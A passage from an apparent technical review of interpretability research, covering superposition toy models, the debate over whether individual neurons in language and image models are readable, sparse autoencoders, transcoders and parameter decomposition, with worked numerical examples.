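With one active feature, the result is nearly right. ReLU has already removed the negative leaks, and a bias of −0.31 would remove the positive ones. That bias would lower the correct reading to 0.69, but using longer directions can partly make up for this. When two features are active, the result is badly wrong because the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent.

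Sparse features can overlap with little harm because such collisions are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens on 81% of inputs, and the network performs better if it represents only two features. Without the ReLU nonlinearity, the harm from the leaks always outweighs the benefit of the extra features, so a purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

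*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version of the model in which all features are equally important, and describes a middle range where the network overlaps some features and drops others.

### What superposition would mean for reading neurons

Suppose feature 1 in the pentagon model points along the first axis, and a researcher records only the first of the model's two numbers. A value of 0.31 could mean that feature 2 is fully active, feature 5 is fully active, or feature 1 is active at about a third of its full strength. The second number would distinguish these cases when only one feature is active, but neither number represents a feature by itself.

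Strictly speaking, these two numbers aren't neurons, because rotating the pentagon would change both of them without changing what the network does. So Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden numbers, which ties the features to particular neurons. As the features became sparser, the neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. Networks could also compute with overlapping features, for example by finding their absolute values.

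If real networks work like this, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may all come from one of its features, so a label based on them will miss the others. A feature may also be spread over several neurons, so no single neuron's label will describe it. Switching off one neuron could then damage several features without fully removing any of them. In the toy models, features that rarely occur together were especially likely to overlap, which would explain why a polysemantic neuron responds to things that seem so unrelated.

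Superposition would also complicate the connections between features. In the pentagon, $W^\top W$ contains a link of 0.31 from feature 1 to feature 2, although the two are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such links a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole. Most features are inactive on any single input, so their links can be ignored when explaining the model's behavior on that input. Explaining its behavior on every input requires separating the meaningful links from the accidental ones.

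The toy models show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues chose the features in advance and made them sparse. Nobody has such a list of features for a real language model. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their best evidence was that the toy models matched an earlier observation that real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning. They expected this mixture to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. The match is only indirect evidence of superposition in real networks, because neurons could respond to several things for other reasons, such as the fixable flaws that Cammarata blames.

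## Can single neurons be read?

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their co-authors made it famous in *Zoom In* (2020), an early paper on the internal parts of image models. The same paper described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car feature in neurons that mainly detect dogs, and later neurons could recover it.

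Early results for language models looked worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), a rater used a rubric to score neurons from a one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI ran an automated study the same year. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, according to Cammarata, who started the project.

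Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to learned features instead. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports the move away from neurons for AlexNet, a 2012 image model. Explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which the model's activations vary most.

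In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the famous examples and that people can read most neurons in modern networks.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Researchers used to study a neuron like 4e:55 by having an algorithm adjust an artificial image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. But the algorithm could take shortcuts. 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay, that InceptionV1's training data contain many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the images whether or not the neuron specifically detected them.

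Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to stay close to the way real photographs activate neuron 4e:55. They also looked for the images that suppress it most. They found that the neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a fox, a flame, the nose of a car or the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things suppress it, including balls, wheels and round faces.

The interpretation of the "dog neurons" needed a similar correction. By tracing signals and cutting connections, the team found that these neurons detect left-right symmetrical objects facing the camera. A car seen from the front activates them, and the signal then goes to separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the particular combination that was supposed to hide the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

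The new reading of 4e:55 is better than the old one because it correctly predicts responses to foxes and flames, which are neither cats nor cars. But two corrected examples provide little evidence about the thousands of other neurons.

Cammarata's retraining experiments cover more of the network. He blames the mess in InceptionV1's last layers on an architecture that made them overflow, and on weak tools that made them look even worse. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using design improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the first studies of InceptionV1, but 99–100% are in the improved version. Better tools explain only part of that increase, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

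He also trained the improved model at sizes that differ by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has a neuron for each kind. This is evidence against the idea that networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated things together, which would make the smallest versions the hardest to read.

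高 describes a harsher test in which he cut a layer of 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were easy to interpret. One of them, which detected curves and rings, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because features in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues overlapped only when they were rarely active, and almost every photograph contains a curve. The experiment with different sizes is more informative because particular kinds of car are rare.

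### Poles and offshoots

A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative. Many recent language models use a different design, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, and $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the first sum, the gate, is 3 and the second is 2, the activation is 5.7. If the second is −2, the activation is −5.7. If the gate is −3, the activation is close to zero in both cases.

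Such a neuron can therefore fire strongly in two directions, and the inputs that push it up may be unrelated to those that push it down. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

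He explains the offshoots by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing, then during training extends to related things, and then to things related to those. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

Under superposition, two things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one doesn't help a researcher guess the other. If the neuron instead developed by recursive generalization, each new response resembles an earlier one, and a researcher can follow the chain. But with enough steps in between, almost any two things will seem related, so finding a plausible chain after training is weak evidence. Watching the neuron acquire its responses in that order during training is much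 better evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broad a "job" can be, as he acknowledges in a footnote. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each could be counted as having one job or several. When he looked closely at strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think the exact score matters much, and cares more about why different things activate the same neuron.

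The 90% figure is hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023 because the models, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood all changed between the two studies.

### Testing the descriptions

A description of a neuron can sound convincing and still be wrong. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions predict what neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most neurons in its MLP layers belong to groups called experts, and a router picks a few of these groups for each token.

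To check how much the weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would mean giving the correct token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction. Concentrating on strong activations therefore covers most of what the expert neurons contribute on average, though an average can hide serious failures on rare or difficult text.

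Tigges and colleagues then traced many separate firings of each neuron to find which earlier neurons had driven the activation and which later neurons it then affected. They grouped firings with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They say, however, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

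Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, the judge, had to work from the description alone. It passed three tests to different degrees:

- *Detection.* The judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* The judge guessed the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. Ablating the neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting the guessed activations in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
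- *Writing.* The judge wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is the easiest of these. Random passages rarely mention any American state, so the description "American states" would score almost as well as "Colorado". An accuracy of 95% is also too low for finding a neuron's firings in a large collection of text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but it would also flag 4,995 in which it doesn't.

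The other two tests are more demanding. A vague description would rarely beat 10 billion tokens of real text, and simulation requires predicting roughly how strongly a neuron responds, as well as what it responds to. The missing 27% means that the descriptions leave out something the model uses, even for strong firings. Tigges and colleagues found the descriptions less precise for weaker firings.

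### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of a neuron cover what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also look at its output. A neuron changes the residual stream only by adding $a w$, where $w$ is a list of numbers fixed by training and $a$ is the neuron's activation, whose size and sign depend on the context. Shone and Dunlap therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which uses neurons to look for hidden behaviours.

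To find out what $w$ means, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian records how much a small change in each earlier number in a model's calculations affects each later number. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text and uses the average to translate a list of numbers from the middle of the model into the words it represents.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pushes the model toward saying "John" when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does the same when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool, because a well-known one is called John the Ripper. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire didn't mention the name. The neuron's inputs mix scripture with hacking, but its effect on the output is simple.

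Cammarata found something similar with the *Titanic* neuron. Some of its apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", and his tool had not shown the connection because it covered only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to studying neurons. Because neurons fire for unrelated inputs, they measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time. This happened in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

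The second objection is that representations change from layer to layer, so a neuron's output might mean one thing in layer 5 and another in layer 20. When researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. They can therefore compare neurons from different layers without a separate translation for each.

The third objection is that facts are spread over so many neurons that nobody could read them. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that facts are spread out, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

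All this depends on the J-lens, and a poor reading from it could hide a second concept in a neuron's output or suggest one that isn't there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy measurements from some positions in the text corrupt the lens's average, and they offer an improved version.

A neuron's firing can also be hard to interpret despite the low rate of mixed outputs. Someone monitoring a model for help with hacking needs to know whether the John neuron fired because of a password cracker or a Gospel, and can't tell from knowing only that the neuron adds "John".

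### What the sides dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates them. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. A network could have either without the other.

Both sides accept that neurons often fire for things that look unrelated, that some neurons really are mixtures, and that many neurons contribute to a single fact. They disagree about how common arbitrary mixtures are and whether a shortage of neurons causes them.

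Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer that is close to full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that the stream needs compression far more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 neurons in total, all add their outputs to a stream that has only 4,096 numbers per token.

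Her other main reason is noise. If the stream and the neurons both contained overlapping features, the interference would build up, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. She also cites VPD, a method that divides a model's parameters into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. One would expect more if those layers computed with many more features than neurons.

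The pentagon model from *Toy Models of Superposition* is a small version of her picture. Its two hidden numbers are like the crowded stream, and its five readings are like readable neurons, because each has its own ReLU and corresponds to one feature.

Linsefors's view would explain both the signs of superposition and why Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap could read so many neurons. But it is mostly an argument about what would work well for a network, and training doesn't always find the best solution. Cammarata's claim about InceptionV1 has more direct support, because the mess disappeared when he changed the architecture. Elhage and colleagues found in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) that a different activation function made substantially more neurons in language models easy to interpret, though not all.

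### Larger models have more to read

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed every model the same 2.9% rise in loss and found how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

Larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The same happened in every family of dense models, meaning models without experts:

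| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Tigges and colleagues also qualify the 92.2% figure. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but didn't prune a shared expert that is always on. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, though 12% would have been enough if they had ranked all the neurons together. That is still sparser than the dense Gemma models. Cammarata's 90% estimate comes from a dense model, where ignoring weak activations is harder to justify.

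The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups of similar tokens from a standard clustering algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective with these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

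None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Even if the claim is true, a person who took five seconds per label would need almost 400 hours to read the labels of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for a single token. Like the clerk with 100 paths through a forest, that person would then have many clear statements but no account of how they combine.

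Most questions can be answered without reading all those neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace particular behaviours through the network and find that small sets of neurons can account for them. A researcher who wants to know why a model produced one answer therefore has far fewer neurons to read than one who wants to understand everything the model computed in producing it.

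Even then, labels may help least on the inputs where people most need them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that the results depend on the texts used in the tests. A neuron that behaves predictably on ordinary prose might not do so on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), or a puzzle whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. The post proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

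The label "adds John" hardly meets that standard for a question about the fourth Gospel, since anyone who reads the question can already guess the answer. The label also doesn't show whether the model would still answer "John" without that neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that removing a fact from a model usually requires changing many neurons, much as changing a forest's prediction usually requires changing many votes.

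## Do learned components work better than neurons?

A concept that involves many neurons may still correspond to a single direction in the space of activations, as each feature does in the pentagon model. A researcher who knew those directions could read them instead of the neurons. Nobody has a list of these directions for a real language model, so researchers train a second network to find candidates. This network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features.

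### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the list of numbers $x$ at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and tries to reproduce it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version on GPT-4:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder, on the left, gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the constant $b$ to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small.

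Suppose an SAE has already learned the five pentagon directions, with $k = 1$ and $b = 0$, and receives the activation (0.9, 0.2):

1. The encoder scores the five features 0.90, 0.47, −0.61, −0.85 and 0.09.
2. TopK keeps only the 0.90 for feature 1.
3. The decoder multiplies 0.90 by feature 1's direction, (1, 0), and returns (0.9, 0).
4. The error is (0, 0.2). Its squared length is 0.04, about 5% of the activation's own squared length of 0.85.

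Older SAEs have no TopK step. They add a sparsity term to the loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the example has a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. A score of 0.85 would lower the loss to 0.1275, even though it makes the reconstruction worse. The sparsity term therefore trains the SAE to give features scores that are too low, which is one reason Gao and colleagues preferred TopK.

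Real SAEs are much larger. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 40,960 features per layer of a small Gemma 3 model, 16 times the dimension of its residual stream, and keeps 64 of them active at a time. The SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides a separate SAE for each layer of models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, so a feature from one layer's SAE has no automatic counterpart in the next layer's.

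To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a defence of SAEs, cites early features with labels such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right. Suppose features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both fully active, so the activation is (0.19, 0.59). Feature 2 gets the highest score, 0.62, and 0.62 times its direction is exactly (0.19, 0.59). The SAE therefore reconstructs the activation with zero error using only feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3.

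Exact coincidences like this should be rarer in thousands of dimensions, but the general problem remains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the next layer uses them. A transcoder can have the same encoder and decoder, but its target is the output of an MLP layer rather than the layer's input:

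$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output. Suppose an MLP layer turns the input (1, 0) into (0, 3). An SAE trained on the input should return (1, 0), while a transcoder should return (0, 3), perhaps through a feature that responds to the first direction and adds three units of the second. A transcoder is itself an MLP layer, with many more neurons than the original but only a few active at once. Researchers can replace the original layer with it and follow its features from layer to layer, which is the basis of attribution graphs. However, a transcoder that gives the right output may compute it differently from the layer it replaces.

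Because a transcoder is a wide, sparse MLP, the fair comparison is with the original MLP after switching off its weak activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes that comparison and concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion, stated in its title, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. ("Key-value memories" is another name for MLP layers.)

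These findings agree with recent work by Cammarata, Tigges and others on reading neurons directly. In 2023, learned features looked far better than neurons. Half the neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model scored zero. The advantage now looks much smaller inside MLP layers. Learned features have a clearer purpose in the residual stream, which has no neurons and is where Linsefors expects superposition.

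### The unexplained remainder

An SAE's error could consist only of features it hasn't learned yet, in which case a larger SAE would reduce it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first tried to predict the error, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation with a linear formula. Suppose an activation has three independent features at right angles to each other, and an SAE has learned only two of them. The error is then the third feature's contribution, and each of its numbers is a fixed weighted sum of the activation's numbers. If the error came from missing features of this sort, a linear formula should predict much of it.

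A linear formula predicted about half of the error for a typical SAE, with a range of 15% to 72%. It predicted the size of the error much better, usually explaining 70–95% of the variation from token to token. Larger SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The rest of the error, the nonlinear part, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features.

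When Engels and colleagues restored either part of the error, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A better method for choosing the active features cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Outputs from the preceding attention and MLP layers predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part.

Gao and colleagues had also found that the error of their SAEs seemed to approach a level above zero as the SAEs grew. They suggested that activations may contain noise, or some structure other than sparse features. The proportional effect on predictions means that at least some of what the SAEs miss isn't harmless noise, which they could leave out without making predictions worse.

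### How much worse the model gets

To measure how much an SAE's omissions worsen a model's predictions, researchers replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions and run the rest of the model. In 2024, doing this to GPT-4 with the 16-million-feature SAE raised its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) added that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

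By another common measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. That measure, "loss recovered", compares the SAE with the effect of setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Zeroing the residual stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing raises the loss from 2 to 10, an SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference still adds 0.144 to the loss, which cuts the probability of the correct token by about 13% on a typical prediction.

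*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more recent figures for nine open models, five of which are in the table. The last column is for a variant that sets aside the direction along which the activations vary most and restores it after the reconstruction.

| Model | Original loss | Added by the SAE | Typical drop in the correct token's probability | Added by the variant |
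|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8% | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 21% | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 11% | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% | 0.078 |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the variant removed 44% of the damage, so one direction caused much of the SAE's problem. Qwen-Scope handles a related problem by excluding extremely large activations from training. These activations occur most often at the first token of a text.

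Most of the SAEs in the table raised the loss by 2–5%, similar to the 2.9% rise when Tigges and colleagues switched off most of the expert neurons' activations. The comparison is rough because the models and the parts replaced are different, but it shows no obvious advantage for learned features over neurons.

When *ReSAE* (2026) replaced the activations in four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once using ordinary SAEs, the combined effect was far from the sum of the four separate effects. A new training method lowered the loss to 2.398 at best, compared with 2.260 for the original model, but with each layer's reconstruction computed from the original activations. The task was harder when each SAE received activations already altered by earlier replacements, as it would in a complete substitute for the model. The new SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's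 predictions better, so choosing between SAEs by reconstruction error alone could have favoured the wrong ones.

### A test on harmful requests

SAE features might be useful even if they leave a lot out. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing them on the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful.

They trained detectors on harmful and harmless prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks. They then tested the detectors on other datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The test also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as repeating a harmful prompt in capital letters.

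The baseline was a linear probe, a linear model that takes the network's activations as inputs. Its AUC on the new prompts was above 0.999, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one.

Smith and colleagues expected a detector built from a few SAE features to do better than a linear probe on new jailbreaks, because using so few features should make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. But a single feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector with about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

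They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of features. The score fell by only 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on the new prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent that the original activations contained. Further training on chat data reduced the drop to 0.039.

One possible reason is that the SAE lacks some of the relevant directions. Another is that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, but thought the result counted against SAEs as a practical tool either way. They found it disheartening but not decisive by itself. Together with other groups' negative results, it led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

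*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from one of those groups, covered a much wider range of tasks, using 113 yes/no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. SAEs occasionally did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept these results but say they only concern tasks in which the researcher chooses a concept in advance and then tries to detect it or make the model express it. An SAE helps little with such tasks, because its reconstruction can't contain information that is missing from the original activation, and someone who wants a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can just ask it to.

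They think SAEs are better for finding concepts the researcher didn't know to look for. For example, a researcher with thousands of news headlines might want to know which concepts predict how many people click. To use linear probes, the researcher would first need a list of candidate concepts, which an SAE supplies.

The argument about lost information doesn't fully explain the harmful-intent result. Losing information can help a detector if the lost part is misleading, which is why Smith and colleagues had expected a few features to do better on new prompts. But the distinction between detection and discovery fits their other findings. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found one for question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected the data before training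 the probes, so the probes that outperformed the SAE also benefited from it.

Later in 2025, Nanda and colleagues looked back on Google DeepMind's work and called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery". Their examples included uncovering a model's hidden goal and finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But simpler methods can also lead to discoveries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found accidental patterns in datasets about as well without SAEs as with them, and Shone and Dunlap use neurons to look for hidden behaviours.

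Even a good list of features can be too long to use. Der, Kamath and Thompson write in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* that a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. They therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of the conversation.

In one example, a model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, but the correct answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest feature of the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the new features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But the new features were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features, because ordinary features often record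 the exact words.

### Dividing the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders are additional networks trained to imitate activations or outputs. Parameter decomposition, developed at Apollo Research and later Goodfire, instead splits the model's own weights into parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe the current form, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

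$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how far its input points along one direction, $V_c$, and adds that amount of another direction, $U_c$, to the output. The same matrix has many such splits:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

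If the model's inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the left-hand split is better, because each input uses only one piece. If they are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the right-hand split is better for the same reason. The weights alone aren't enough to determine which split is better, so the method also needs data.

The pieces of a good decomposition must add up to the original weights. On any input, switching off any combination of the inactive pieces must leave the output unchanged. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and as few pieces as possible should be needed for each input. A separate network learns to predict which pieces are needed.

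The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), worked on toy models. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the simple pieces above and tested them by switching off inactive ones at random. VPD (2026) also searches for the combination of inactive pieces whose removal does the most damage. It was the first version to decompose a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 28 million parameters (not counting the embeddings, which convert tokens to and from lists of numbers).

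The pieces add up to the model's weights, so the full set leaves nothing out. But the explanation of a particular output uses only the active pieces, which reproduce the output only approximately.

Decomposing a large model this way would take an enormous amount of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts that process a chosen kind of text. Everything else goes into one catch-all component for each matrix. During training, the catch-all stays on for ordinary text. On the chosen text, the method turns it down by whatever amount does the most damage, so the small components have to process that text without relying on it.

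A decomposition on CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces instead of 9,972. On CSS, the original model assigned its own likely next tokens about 1.8 times as much probability, on average, as a model made only of those pieces did. On other languages, the ratio was more than seven. The pieces are therefore specific to CSS, but they are far from a perfect copy of how the original model processes it.

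A second experiment tested whether the pieces were parts of the model's mechanism. A 12-layer model had learned the Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of pieces that looked responsible and swapped their output directions. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text barely changed. This is strong evidence for those pieces, because nothing in training had prepared them for a swap and the researchers tried no other pairs. However, the experiment covered only two short memorised phrases, which are an easy case.

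If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the same output, a decomposition that must use few pieces can reproduce the output with one of them and treat the other as inactive. In the targeted version, the second mechanism becomes part of the catch-all component. Similarly, when a forest is compressed exactly, 18 trees can reproduce the predictions of 1,000 without showing what the other 982 predicted.

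Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether a decomposition can miss backup mechanisms by building a toy model with two attention layers that could each copy a number on their own. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces. They also looked for pieces that mattered much more in the extracted circuit than in the full model, which would suggest that the full model had a backup the circuit lacked. They found preliminary evidence of missing backups for CSS and none for the numpy and pandas phrases. Someone who used an incomplete decomposition to delete dangerous knowledge from a model could remove one copy and leave another in place.

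### Training a network with few connections

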